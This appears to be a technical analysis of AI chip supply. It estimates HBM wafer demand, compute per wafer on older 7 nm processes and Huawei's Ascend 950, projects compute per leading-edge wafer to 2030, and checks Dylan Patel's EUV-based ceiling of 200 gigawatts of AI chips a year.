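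HBM needs so many wafers partly because a wide interface and the vertical connections through the stack take up area on each die, and partly because a single bad layer can ruin a finished stack. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and that HBM4, the version in Rubin, could raise this to close to four times.

Patel's figure of 170,000 DRAM wafers is more consistent with a rough check than his 3 nm figure is. Each Rubin package has eight stacks of twelve DRAM dies, so a gigawatt needs 31 to 38 million dies. If each die covers 130 mm² and 65% of dies end up in working stacks, the HBM takes 104,000 to 127,000 wafers.

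The host processors' memory also needs wafers. Each Vera can have 1,024 to 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, while the two Rubins beside it together have 576 gigabytes of HBM. HBM takes more area per bit, so the processor's memory needs only 44 to 89% as many wafers as the HBM. This brings the total to 150,000 to 240,000 wafers, a range that includes Patel's figure, though the die size and yield are assumptions.

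HBM per GPU package rose from 80 gigabytes in the H100 to 288 in the GB300 (Patel, Nishball and Chen, *Another Giant Leap*, 2025). Part of that increase came from the GB300 having two compute dies instead of one. Capacity per compute die rose only from 80 to 144 gigabytes, and it is still 144 in Rubin. Rubin's dies are much faster, so memory per unit of FP8 compute has fallen by more than half since the H100.

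If that decline stopped, memory would take tool time away from logic. For example, if the next accelerator had the same speed as Rubin but twice the HBM, and DRAM technology did not change, each gigawatt would need 2.4 to 2.5 million exposures instead of 2 million. A fixed number of tools could then supply 17 to 21% fewer systems.

Ordinary DRAM would provide three or four times as many bits per wafer as HBM, but it is so much slower that the processor would be idle most of the time. An HBM4 stack transfers about 2.5 terabytes per second through roughly 13 mm of the processor's edge. According to Patel, ordinary DDR5 memory transfers 64 to 128 gigabytes per second through the same length, which is 20 to 40 times less. A company could accept the slower speed for work without a deadline, but Patel doubts that many customers want slower models.

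Wafers diverted from phone and PC memory would yield fewer bits of HBM than of ordinary DRAM, because HBM takes three to four times the area per bit. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% cut in consumer shipments would free ordinary DRAM equal in bits to nearly 80% of 2026's demand for HBM. If the same wafers were used to make HBM, they would supply only 20 to 27% of that demand.

For now, memory makers are limited more by factory space than by EUV tools. They built few new factories after losing money in 2023, and Patel expects no meaningful new space until late 2027 or 2028. After that, they could need fewer exposures per bit if they can stack memory cells vertically within each die. Patel thinks this 3D DRAM will probably arrive by the end of the decade or early in the next, but memory makers would have to replace much of the other equipment in their factories to produce it.

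## Judging what an older 7 nm wafer is worth

Factories can make 7 nm wafers with little or no EUV light, so older production lines could in principle add computing power even if EUV tools are scarce. A current accelerator design moved back to TSMC's N7 process would provide roughly 19 to 30% as much computing power per wafer as Nvidia's Rubin does on N3P, and each operation would take two to three times as much energy. Huawei's newest Ascend chips, which the Chinese foundry SMIC makes on a 7 nm-class process, provide only 6 to 11% as much per wafer as Rubin. 7 nm wafers are worth using if leading-edge wafers run out before electricity and memory do.

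### The case for old factories and the reply to it

In a March 2026 interview with Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued for using old factories. He noted that 16-bit performance rose only about threefold from the A100 to the B100, the slower version of Blackwell. Part of that gain came from design improvements that engineers could repeat on 7 nm, so the newer process seemed to contribute little. He guessed offhand that 7 nm output matches the 150,000 wafers a month he assumed for 3 nm. He suggested that those wafers might add 50 or 100 gigawatts, even with a 50% penalty.

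The threefold ratio is about right for wafers, though too low for packages. A B100 package reaches about 1.8 petaFLOP/s in dense 16-bit arithmetic, almost six times as much as an A100, but it contains two dies, so the ratio per die is 2.9. However, a company choosing between 7 nm and 3 nm wafers should compare the A100 with Rubin, which provides 6.6 times as much 16-bit compute per wafer and 14 times as much 8-bit compute.

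Gigawatts are also a misleading unit here, because they measure electricity rather than computing power. At 150,000 wafers a month, a year's output of A100s would draw about 25 gigawatts, and the data centres housing them would draw about 63 if GPUs use 40% of the power. That is within Dwarkesh Patel's range. But all those chips would do only as much 8-bit arithmetic as 6 or 7 gigawatts of Rubin systems.

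Dylan Patel accepted that companies might turn to old factories if computing became valuable enough. He first objected that a 16-bit comparison understates the gap, since Nvidia designed Rubin mostly for shorter number formats. A new 7 nm chip could use short formats too, but he expected it to trail by more than the difference in FLOP/s, because large models run on many chips. If each chip does less work, operators must split a model over more of them, and more data has to move between chips, which is at most a tenth as fast as moving it within one.

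This objection is sound, but his main evidence for it is weak. The 20-fold inference gap he cited is between Hopper and Blackwell, which are made on nearly the same process. Better networking contributes to that gap, and a 7 nm chip could use much of the same networking. Designers can also put several dies in one package at 7 nm, as Huawei has shown. But as Dylan Patel pointed out, they can do the same at 3 nm, so packaging doesn't remove the newer process's advantage.

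### A modern accelerator redesigned for N7

We can estimate what a modern design would achieve on N7 by starting from one Rubin die, which performs 8,750 teraFLOP/s in dense FP8. Suppose an N7 die has the same area and does as many operations per transistor in each clock cycle. Then:

**FP8 teraFLOP/s per N7 die = 8,750 × (N7 density ÷ Rubin's density) × (N7 clock ÷ Rubin's clock)**

Rubin has 210 million transistors per mm² and runs at 2.38 GHz. The low case uses the A100's values, 66 million per mm² and 1.41 GHz. The high case raises the A100's density by 25%, about what Nvidia gained from better layout between the H100 and B200, and assumes a clock of 1.8 GHz. These values give 1,630 to 2,580 teraFLOP/s per die. At the same yields as Rubin, a 7 nm wafer would provide 59 to 93 petaFLOP/s, or 19 to 30% of the 315 from a Rubin wafer. The percentages are the same in FP4.

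The top of this range is optimistic, since it exceeds the 81 petaFLOP/s from a wafer of B200s, which use a newer process. But N7 is mature, so more of its dies may work than the 60% assumed for Rubin. If 75% did, the range would rise to 23 to 37%.

TSMC's claimed power reductions from N7 to N3P imply that N7 logic uses 2.3 to 2.4 times as much energy as N3P logic at equal speed. The HBM would use no more energy than it does now, which lowers the ratio for the whole package to about 2. Moving data between dies would raise the ratio again, because an N7 system needs 7 to 11 dies to match one Rubin package and 490 to 770 to match a rack of 72. A ratio of 2 to 3 allows for that extra traffic, although the upper end is a guess.

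The chips around the accelerators could cancel the benefit of using old wafers. If every 100 wafers of Rubin dies need 60 more 3 nm wafers for processors, switches and optical chips, each 3 nm wafer spent on complete Rubin systems supports 0.63 wafers' worth of Rubin compute. If every N7 die needed as much 3 nm support as a Rubin die, each 3 nm wafer spent on that support would add only 0.31 to 0.49 wafers' worth, so using the old wafers would reduce total compute. A slower die should need less support, but old factories help most if they also make the processors and switches.

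### Huawei's Ascend 950

Huawei is a useful case because export controls keep EUV tools out of China. SemiAnalysis took apart a Huawei phone chip to examine N+3, SMIC's newest 7 nm-class process. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, put N+3's logic density at 113 million transistors per mm², slightly above the 108 million of TSMC's N6, an improved N7 that uses some EUV. SMIC reaches this density by forming its finest wires with quadruple patterning, which turns each printed line into four through repeated coating and etching. The extra steps raise costs and create more chances for error.

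N+3 is also much less efficient than newer processes. When both draw about 4.5 watts, the main core of Apple's M1, a 5 nm chip from 2020, is 57% faster than Huawei's. Ahmad and Wagner attribute part of such gaps to Huawei's core designs.

Huawei's 2026 AI chip, the Ascend 950, is a better test of SMIC than the 910B and 910C, because TSMC made the vast majority of the dies in those chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. The 950's package has two compute dies of about 400 mm² each, down from about 665 mm² in the 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to improve yield. In its example, a defect density that leaves 70% of SMIC's 137 mm² phone dies working would leave only 12% of 800 mm² dies working.

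The Poisson formula gives a yield of 35% for a 400 mm² die at that defect density. A wafer holds about 137 such dies, of which 48 would work, enough for 24 two-die packages. The same wafer would yield fewer than eight working 800 mm² dies, so dividing the silicon into smaller dies triples the output.

Huawei can also sell partly defective dies. It rates the full chip at 1 petaFLOP/s in FP8 but lists a server with eight of them at 6.43 petaFLOP/s, or about 0.8 per chip. CSET found that Huawei had also reduced the number of active cores in the 910B, probably because of poor yields or limited capacity at SMIC.

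The table's low case for the Ascend uses a die yield of 35% and a packaging yield of 80%. The high case uses 60% and 90%, with an average of 0.9 petaFLOP/s per package to allow for partly disabled dies. These yields are assumptions, since neither company publishes them.

| | A100 (N7) | Redesigned chip (N7) | Ascend 950 (N+3) | Rubin (N3P) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8-bit petaFLOP/s per wafer | 22 | 59–93 | 19–33 | 315 |
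| Share of Rubin's compute per wafer | 7% | 19–30% | 6–11% | 100% |
| 8-bit teraFLOP per joule | 1.6 | 2.5–4.9 | 1.3 | 7.6–9.7 |

The Ascend 950 does 1.7 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per square millimetre as the A100, so Huawei's design is an advance, but SMIC's lower yields cancel most of that gain. Even with perfect yields, the Ascend would reach only 12% of Rubin's performance per square millimetre, well below the estimate for the redesigned chip. That estimate therefore describes what Nvidia might achieve with a mature TSMC process, and other companies could do much worse.

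The Ascend's energy figure comes from the Atlas 350 card. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* lists it at 1.56 petaFLOP/s in FP4 and 600 watts. Rubin does six to seven times as much arithmetic per joule. The gap may be wider for whole systems. Huawei's 64-chip Atlas 950 cabinet has a 100-kilowatt power supply. If the cabinet drew all of that power, a Rubin rack would do 9 to 11 times as much FP8 arithmetic per joule, but the cabinet probably uses less.

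Huawei compensates by connecting more chips, up to 8,192 in its Atlas 950 SuperPoD compared with 72 in Nvidia's Rubin rack. Epoch AI notes that any GPU in the Rubin rack can reach any other at full speed, while distant chips in Huawei's system share links that can become congested. Performance therefore depends heavily on software that keeps most traffic between neighbouring chips. The approach could suit mixture-of-experts models, but Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge it.

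Large Huawei systems also take up far more space than Nvidia's. Peddie's *Huawei 950 SuperCluster isn't so super* compares 160 Huawei cabinets, totaling 16 exaFLOP/s in FP4, with five Nvidia racks totaling 18 exaFLOP/s. The Nvidia figure matches Rubin's sparse peak. On dense figures, Nvidia would need seven racks to match the 160 cabinets.

*Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (Cooter, 2026) reports that the next Ascend, the 960, will arrive nine months early. Huawei plans to double performance per chip, but Epoch AI expects the company to stay on N+3 and to get most of the gain from larger dies or more dies per package. Compute per wafer would then rise much less than compute per chip. The same applies to LogicFolding, Huawei's plan to stack two layers of logic in Ascend chips from 2030. Stacking doubles the transistors above a given area of the package but also uses twice as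 much wafer area. Any gain per wafer has to come from shorter wires, which save energy and allow faster clocks.

### How much capacity is spare

TSMC does not disclose how much of its 7 nm capacity is idle, and Dwarkesh Patel's 150,000 wafers a month was a guess at total output, most of which may already have buyers. If the estimate for the redesigned chip is right, every 10,000 spare N7 wafers a month would add as much compute each year as the accelerators in 1 to 2 gigawatts of Rubin systems, but would use two to three times the power. If a quarter of the guessed 150,000 were available, they would add as much compute each year as 4 to 7 gigawatts of Rubin systems. That is 2 to 4% of the 200 gigawatts a year that Dylan Patel forecasts for 2030.

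More is known about China. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) conservatively estimated SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Phone chips use much of this capacity, but Huawei could take more of it. Epoch AI expects about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, which would need 29,000 to 56,000 wafers at the yields above, or 4 to 10% of SMIC's yearly capacity.

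Memory is the tighter limit. Patel and colleagues concluded that SMIC could make far more Ascend dies than China had HBM for. Scarce HBM also weakens the case for old wafers outside China. If HBM is the bottleneck, putting it on 7 nm chips instead of Rubins lowers total FLOP/s, because a slower die does less arithmetic with the same amount of memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 2026 chips provide 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte as Huawei's.

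Huawei has responded by using cheaper memory where speed matters less. Epoch AI believes the 950PR, which makes up about half of expected 2026 Ascend output, uses memory similar to that in phones. Huawei intends the chip for processing prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory bandwidth. Prompt processing is probably the best use for spare 7 nm wafers elsewhere too.

### When the extra power is worth paying for

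The price of electricity is rarely the obstacle. If GPUs use 40% of a data centre's power, each H100 accounts for about 1.75 kilowatts of the total, which costs 14 cents an hour at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Dylan Patel puts the full cost of an H100 at $1.40 an hour over five years, and he has seen AI companies sign contracts at up to $2.40. Doubling or tripling the energy would add 14 to 28 cents an hour, much less than the $1 difference between the full cost and the highest contract price.

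A shortage of power capacity matters far more, because a gigawatt site filled with redesigned N7 chips would provide only a third to a half as much compute as one filled with Rubins. An operator with limited power should therefore first install every Rubin it can get, and use 7 nm chips only for power that would otherwise go unused.

China meets that condition more easily than the United States. In an earlier conversation, Patel said that power and data-centre construction did not restrict China at all. Chinese companies also have limited access to better chips. According to Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, DeepSeek is planning a gigawatt-scale cluster of 950DTs, the version of the Ascend 950 with HBM. At 100 kilowatts per 64-chip cabinet, a gigawatt could power 640,000 of these chips, twice as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

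## Projecting compute per wafer to 2030

In 2030, a leading-edge wafer will probably provide about twice as much AI computing power as a wafer of Rubin chips now, if the number format stays the same. That is growth of 18% a year, half the rate since 2017. Extending the best-format trend would give an eightfold gain, but chips would have to calculate with numbers of about one bit.

### What the announced chips add

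Nvidia's next accelerator, Rubin Ultra, is due in 2027. The original design had four compute dies and reached 100 petaFLOP/s in FP4, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027*. Nvidia advertises 50 petaFLOP/s for the two-die Rubin, so each die provides 25 petaFLOP/s in both chips. heise online's *Kyber Rack* gives the Ultra's dies the same area as Rubin's, 800 mm². The four-die design would therefore have doubled the compute per package without increasing the compute per wafer.

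Nvidia has reportedly dropped that design. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (2026) relays a SemiAnalysis report that the company cut the design from four dies to two, and from 16 HBM stacks to 8, because it doubted it could manufacture the larger package reliably. TrendForce cites an estimate that four dies would have needed a package 7.5 to 8 times the size of the exposure field. The change halves the planned performance per package but does not reduce compute per wafer, and may raise it slightly if fewer finished packages fail.

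Nvidia has not confirmed the change. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) also reports that the 144-package rack for Rubin Ultra has been delayed by more than a year, which would keep the largest group of directly connected GPUs at 72 packages through 2027. In November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said "our roadmap is on track" and gave no details.

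Rubin Ultra improves an existing architecture, so any gain in compute per wafer would probably resemble Blackwell Ultra's. Blackwell Ultra has 1.5 times the peak dense FP4 throughput of the Blackwell version in GB200 systems. Both are made on the same process, and the gain came mostly from giving up circuits that handle longer number formats.

The next new process arrives with Feynman, expected in the second half of 2028 on TSMC's A16, according to *英伟达加速推进下代芯片架构* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Another 凤凰网 article, *消息称英伟达下一代 GPU“Feynman”使用台积电A16制程* (2026), traces the report to the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes, so the choice of process is not official. Feynman would also stack its dies. Ibarra and colleagues describe it as a completely new architecture for which programmers will have to rewrite much of their low-level code, as they did for Blackwell, so its actual speed may stay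 below its peak for some time.

AMD's MI455X accelerator, announced in July 2026, already combines 2 nm and 3 nm dies and has 320 billion transistors in total, according to 凤凰网's *全球首颗2nm GPU来了！苏姿丰甩出“最强AI机架”，CPU性能干翻英伟达* (2026). Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD Unleashes Instinct MI455X GPU, A 320 Billion Transistor Behemoth*, gives a peak of 40 petaFLOP/s in FP4. If that figure is for dense arithmetic, the chip does 20% more FP4 arithmetic per transistor than Rubin. Calculating its compute per wafer would also require the area of the dies on each process.

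Günsch's *AMD Instinct und Helios* reports that AMD plans to release the MI500, with HBM4E memory, in 2027 and the MI600 in 2028. AMD says the MI500 will have over 2,000 times the inference throughput of the MI300X. Multiplying the MI300X's dense 16-bit peak of 1.3 petaFLOP/s by 2,000 gives 2,600 petaFLOP/s, which is 65 times the MI455X's FP4 peak. A single new package cannot plausibly provide this, so the claim must also include larger systems, better software or a favourable choice of test, and it cannot be used to estimate growth in compute per wafer.

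Google's and Amazon's chips will not gain from a newer process in the near term. TrendForce expects Google's TPU v7 and TPU v8 and Amazon's Trainium 3 to use TSMC's 3 nm node, the same generation as Rubin.

Packages will keep growing even without a four-die Rubin Ultra. TechNews' *輝達 Feynman 晶片有望搶頭香* (2026) reports analyst Ming-Chi Kuo's forecast that TSMC will begin production with a new packaging method, CoPoS, in the second half of 2028. CoPoS is meant for packages larger than 9.5 exposure fields, so it would again raise only compute per package.

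### Three cases for 2030

A projection should multiply only the gains that apply to a fixed area of silicon:

**gain per wafer = density gain × clock gain × design gain × format gain**

The lowest case counts only gains from the manufacturing process. Based on TSMC's claims for mixed chips, N2 is about 1.11 times as dense as the N3P process used for Rubin (1.15 ÷ 1.04), and A14 is 1.2 times as dense as N2. A 2030 accelerator on A14 would have 1.33 times Rubin's density. TSMC plans volume production of A14 in 2028, but Nvidia's accelerators have usually followed a new node by two or three years, so the 2030 chip may still be on A16. In that case the gain is only a factor of about 1.2. If the chip uses A14 and gets the full 15% speed gain that TSMC offers as an alternative to lower power, the gain is a factor of 1.53.

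The middle case adds design improvements of 10% a year, within the 7 to 12% a year that Nvidia achieved between the H100 and B200 on almost the same process. Density figures support a similar rate, since transistor density from the A100 to Rubin grew about 9% a year faster than the gains TSMC claims for mixed chips.

The highest case extends best-format growth at 1.7× a year. Its range uses the slowest and fastest growth rates between pairs of chips since the V100.

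| Case | Yearly factor | 2030 level (Rubin = 1) | Range for 2030 | FP4 petaFLOP/s per wafer in 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Node gains only | 1.07× | 1.3 | 1.2–1.5 | 840 |
| Node plus modest design gains | 1.18× | 1.9 | 1.6–2.4 | 1,230 |
| Best-format trend continues | 1.70× | 8.4 | 6–19 | 5,300, in a shorter format than FP4 |

The first two cases apply equally to 16-bit, FP8 and FP4 arithmetic. With modest design gains, a wafer would provide about 140 petaFLOP/s in 16-bit formats, compared with 72 for a Rubin wafer.

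If 16-bit compute per wafer kept growing at its past rate of 28 to 37% a year, it would reach 2.7 to 3.5 times Rubin's level by 2030. This looks too high because two of the main sources of that growth are weakening. Transistors per wafer grew by 26% a year from the V100 to Rubin, but TSMC's claims imply growth of only 7% a year from Rubin's process to A14. The other source is power per wafer, which Nvidia raised three- to fourfold from the V100 to Rubin.

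The yearly factors are averages, and actual growth will come in steps. If Rubin Ultra stays on 3 nm and Feynman ships late in 2028, most of the gain will come in 2029 and 2030. The average wafer made in 2028 may provide barely more compute than a Rubin wafer, especially if Feynman's yields start low, whereas smooth growth of 18% a year would put it at 1.4 times Rubin's level.

### Few halvings of the number format remain

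Compute per wafer would reach 8.4 times Rubin's level only if the number format contributed a factor of 4.3 on top of the middle case's 1.95. Each halving of the number length has usually doubled throughput, so this would take slightly more than two halvings, and two would already shorten the numbers from 4 bits to 1.

Even those halvings would each shrink the data by less than half, because FP4 numbers need shared scaling factors, which also take up space. Nvidia's version, NVFP4, attaches an 8-bit factor to every 16 numbers, so each number takes up 4.5 bits. With the same scaling, 2-bit numbers would take 2.5 bits and 1-bit numbers 1.5, so two halvings would cut the data by a factor of 3, not 4.

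Developers already use 4-bit numbers for inference. The cloud company CoreWeave used the 4-bit format NVFP4 on both systems when it compared Rubin with Blackwell on DeepSeek R1. There is less evidence of 4-bit training, and IFP knew of no flagship model trained in FP4 as of 2025.

Formats below 4 bits have so far mainly saved memory. Rubin's 3-bit codes store each of a model's parameters in 3.125 bits, including the lookup tables. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, would shrink from about 1,490 gigabytes in a common 4-bit format to 1,090 gigabytes. But the chip still multiplies at its FP8 rate, which is half its FP4 rate.

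Accuracy is also uncertain. It helps that the lookup table's eight values can be set wherever a model's parameters cluster, but 512 parameters share each table, while NVFP4 has a separate scale for every 16. Ibarra and colleagues expect accuracy to depend on how developers choose the values and whether they keep sensitive layers in longer formats. Taalas's hard-wired chip also mixes 3-bit and 6-bit parameters.

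Some inference could move from 4-bit to 2-bit arithmetic by 2030. Combined with the middle case, this would raise compute per wafer to 3.9 times Rubin's FP4 level, or growth of 41% a year. A forecast that assumes a second halving, to 1-bit arithmetic, needs evidence that large models still work at that precision, and results from 3-bit storage don't show that they do.

Usable compute could nevertheless grow faster than the hardware, because many developers have not yet adopted the formats that Rubin supports. A company that switches from training in 16-bit formats on Rubin today to training in FP8 on a 2030 chip would gain a factor of 4.4 from the new format and 1.95 from the newer chip. The total, 8.5, happens to match the best-format case. Most of this is a one-time gain that the company could already get on Rubin.

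### Heat and memory bandwidth

TSMC's claimed power reductions from N3P to A14 would together roughly halve the energy per operation at the same speed. Heat per square millimetre would then fall by about a third in the node-only case. In the middle case, it would stay close to Rubin's 1.1 to 1.4 watts per mm², which liquid cooling already handles. An 8.4-fold gain in compute per wafer without shorter number formats would produce 4.6 to 5.9 watts per mm², so the best-format trend depends on shorter formats to limit heat as well as to increase speed.

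Memory is more likely to limit the middle case. Rubin reads about 22 terabytes per second from its eight HBM stacks, 2.8 times as much as Blackwell Ultra, while its dense FP4 peak is 2.3 times as high, so bandwidth kept up with arithmetic. To keep up again, bandwidth per stack would have to rise from about 2.8 terabytes per second to 5.4 by 2030. That is a smaller increase than the last one, but it would require additional power.

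At 5 picojoules per bit, the typical DRAM figure from Ho and colleagues, Rubin's memory would use about 900 watts at full bandwidth. Newer HBM is probably more efficient, but even at half the energy per bit, doubling the bandwidth would add about 450 watts to each package. If Nvidia instead increased bandwidth more slowly, peak FLOP/s per wafer could still double, but text generation would benefit much less.

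### What could raise the gain

3D stacking could raise compute per leading-edge wafer the most, but only if the lower die doesn't need a leading-edge wafer too. Suppose logic fills half of an accelerator die, and memory and input-output circuits fill the other half. If designers move everything except the logic to a second die underneath, the upper die can hold twice as much logic. Compute per leading-edge wafer could then nearly double if the lower die can be made on an older process without EUV. If the lower die has the same area and also comes from a leading-edge wafer, the chip uses twice as much leading-edge silicon for twice the logic, so compute per wafer doesn't rise.

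AMD's MI455X looks closer to the second arrangement, since it uses 2 nm and 3 nm dies. In practice, designers also have to keep the fastest memory next to the arithmetic circuits. If they moved only half of the other circuits, logic would grow from 50% of the upper die to 67%, a 1.33-fold gain. Rubin's design already includes part of this gain, because its input-output circuits are on separate chiplets.

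Stacking also shortens connections, which saves energy and increases bandwidth, which would help with the memory problem. But heat from one layer has to pass through the other, and a failed bond can destroy two good dies. TSMC is preparing for wide use. 凤凰网 reports that TSMC plans a stacking capacity of 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027, up from an earlier target of 20,000 for the end of 2026. That would be 600,000 wafers a year, more than the roughly 400,000 advanced wafers that the four largest AI chip designers used in 2025.

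Specialised chips offer smaller gains in peak arithmetic. Patel and colleagues give a dense FP4 peak of 20 petaFLOP/s for Rubin CPX, a single-die chip that Nvidia designed for processing prompts. At that time, they put the ordinary two-die Rubin at 33.3 petaFLOP/s, or 16.7 per die. The CPX die is therefore 20% faster than an ordinary Rubin die by their figures, or 14% faster by Rubin's final specification. Its memory bandwidth is only 2 terabytes per second, about a tenth of Rubin's, but it uses cheaper graphics memory instead of HBM. Avoiding HBM matters more than the extra arithmetic if HBM is scarce.

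Most evidence for AI-assisted chip design still comes from simulation. *From LLM to Silicon* (Ganti and Xu, 2026) describes a system that uses reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error, to choose the number of cores, the size of their memories and the division of work between them. The system produced designs for seven processes from 28 nm to 3 nm without manual retuning. For the 3 nm design, Ganti and Xu's model predicts 29,809 tokens per second on Llama 3.1 8B with 16-bit numbers. They work for the company that developed the system, and they did not manufacture a chip.

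Their prediction does not imply more compute per wafer than Nvidia achieves. At about 16 billion operations per token, it amounts to roughly 480 teraFLOP/s, a quarter of one Rubin die's 16-bit peak. The design also keeps all 15 gigabytes of the model's parameters in memory beside the cores. If that memory is SRAM, it would cover about 3,500 mm² at 3 nm densities, about the area of four full-size dies.

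Better design tools also have limited room to increase computing power per unit of chip area. Rubin performs 10.9 trillion dense FP8 operations per second per square millimetre. Nvidia's experimental 5 nm accelerator, which is almost entirely arithmetic and local memory, reached 11.8 trillion. With the 1.6-fold logic gain from 5 nm to 3 nm, the same circuit would reach about 19 trillion, or 1.7 times Rubin's rate. At Rubin's higher clock speed, the ratio would be 2.3. A complete chip could not reach either figure unless AI also found much smaller arithmetic circuits. AI tools could help sooner by shortening the design time, now a year or more, so that each new process comes into use earlier.

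### The physical limit on efficiency

Ho and colleagues' estimate of a 200-fold improvement over the H100 comes from a model with two terms, one for switching transistors and one for charging the wires between them:

**energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)**

They consider 4-bit operations and give each quantity a range for the best chip that conventional technology could produce:

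| Quantity | Range |
| --- | --- |
| Energy per transistor switch | 0.03–1 attojoules |
| Transistor switches per operation | 30–3,000 |
| Wire capacitance | 0.2–2 picofarads per centimetre |
| Average wire length | 12.5–190 nm |
| Wires charged per operation | 30–3,000 |
| Supply voltage | 0.1–0.6 volts |

At the geometric midpoint of each range, switching uses about 52 attojoules per operation and the wires use about 55, which allows 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. The published estimate is about half that, 4.7 × 10¹⁵. Ho and colleagues drew values at random across the ranges, and in many draws one large term makes up most of the total energy.

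To compare this with the H100's 16-bit efficiency, they assume that energy rises with the square of the number of bits and divide by 16, which gives 207 times the H100's level. The standard deviation is a factor of five, so the one-standard-deviation range is about 40 to 1,000 times.

Real chips gain less from lower precision than that square rule predicts. On a B200, moving from 16 to 4 bits raises throughput 4-fold, not 16-fold. Comparing directly in FP4 avoids the conversion, and the estimated limit is still 240 to 310 times higher than Rubin's peak of 15 to 19 trillion FP4 operations per joule.

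Much of that room depends on changes the industry does not expect soon. The 2022 industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite projected that the gate pitch would shrink only from 48 to 38 nm by 2037, with a voltage of 0.6 volts and no fall in wire capacitance. Putting those values into the model, with 300 wires per operation, gives a limit of about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, which is 13 to 16 times Rubin's efficiency.

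The estimate is optimistic in that it includes the energy used by wires inside the arithmetic units and leaves out the energy used to move data to and from external memory. But it also excludes technologies that might allow larger gains, including analogue computing, optical links and reversible circuits (which recover the energy stored in a transistor instead of turning it into heat). None of this limits a forecast for 2030. If work per joule grows by a third each year, a 207-fold gain over the H100 would take until about 2041, and a 40-fold gain until about 2035.

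### How an earlier forecast has fared

In 2022, Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* forecast that GPUs would stop improving between 2027 and 2035, at 100 to 1,000 teraFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic without matrix units. Epoch AI fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all past progress. It then assumed limits on how small transistors could get and how few of them a core could use.

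Rubin is already within the predicted range. Each of its 224 SMs performs 128 32-bit multiply-adds per cycle, which at 2.38 GHz gives about 136 teraFLOP/s, or about 68 per die. Nvidia's datasheet lists 67 teraFLOP/s for the single-die H100, so throughput per die has barely changed in four years and nearly all of the increase came from the second die.

Transistor limits did not cause this apparent early plateau. Nvidia more than doubled the number of transistors per die over the same period and used them mainly for matrix units and shorter formats. Rubin's 16-bit matrix peak is 29 times its ordinary 32-bit peak, and its FP4 peak is 256 times that 32-bit peak. A forecaster who applied the 2022 model to AI computing would have missed nearly all of the relevant growth.

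The forecast's timing has a separate weakness, because the model uses node names to measure transistor size. Its median limit for that size is 1.5 nm. TSMC's A14, which the industry calls a 1.4 nm process, would pass that limit in 2028, although its gates will still be tens of nanometres apart.

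## Combining the per-wafer gain with a limited supply of wafers

Once AI has taken nearly all the leading-edge wafers it can get, annual production of AI compute will probably grow about 1.4× a year. EUV tools would contribute a factor of about 1.2, and better chips on each wafer a factor of 1.18. Production now grows about 2.5× a year, mostly because AI is using a rising share of the world's wafers. That share can perhaps double only once more, and could do so by about 2028.

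### How Patel gets to 200 gigawatts

Patel's ceiling starts from his estimate that a gigawatt of Rubin systems needs about 2 million EUV exposures. At 75 wafers an hour and 90% uptime, one tool completes about 591,000 a year. Therefore:

**2,000,000 ÷ 591,000 = 3.4 tools per gigawatt**

Patel rounds this to 3.5. He starts with 250 to 300 installed tools and adds 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to 100 in 2030, for a total of about 700. Dividing 700 by 3.5 gives 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants a gigawatt a week by then, which is about a quarter of that output.

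The figure is an upper limit because it assumes every tool is used for AI, with none for phones or PCs. It also counts tools delivered during 2030 as if they had worked all year. If those tools worked for half the year on average, the limit would be 186 gigawatts.

Other assumptions make the ceiling too low. Patel keeps the number of EUV layers per wafer, the speed of the tools and the power drawn by each wafer's chips at today's values, and says he ignored gains in tool speed for simplicity. His wafer count per gigawatt may also reflect low early yields. Mature production probably needs 26,000 to 39,000 wafers at 3 nm per gigawatt, in which case 700 tools could support 250 to 290 gigawatts a year.

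Enverus, an energy-data company, forecasts only 25 gigawatts of AI chips in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35. Most of the difference from Patel's estimate comes from AI's share of EUV exposures, which Enverus expects to be about 30% in 2030, up from 20 to 25% in 2025. At 30%, Patel's method would give 60 gigawatts. Enverus's forecast still looks too low, because Patel counts about 20 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity in the United States in 2026 alone.

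### A larger and faster fleet of tools

ASML's plans have changed since Patel made his estimate in March 2026. The table compares his path with two that follow ASML's July plan through 2028, including the increase for 2028 that the company was still investigating. It assumes 275 tools at the end of 2025 and fills in Patel's figures for 2028 and 2029.

| | Patel's path | ASML's plan, then constant output | ASML's plan, then 30% more each year |
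| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools shipped in 2026 | 70 | 65 | 65 |
| 2027 | 80 | 85 | 85 |
| 2028 | 87 | 110 | 110 |
| 2029 | 93 | 110 | 143 |
| 2030 | 100 | 110 | 186 |
| Fleet at the end of 2030 | 705 | 755 | 864 |
| Fleet growth per year | 1.21× | 1.22× | 1.26× |
| Gigawatts per year at 3.5 tools each | 201 | 216 | 247 |

The new plans raise the fleet's growth rate only slightly, because each year's deliveries add to a large number of existing tools. In the last column, yearly shipments nearly triple between 2026 and 2030, but the fleet grows only 26% a year.

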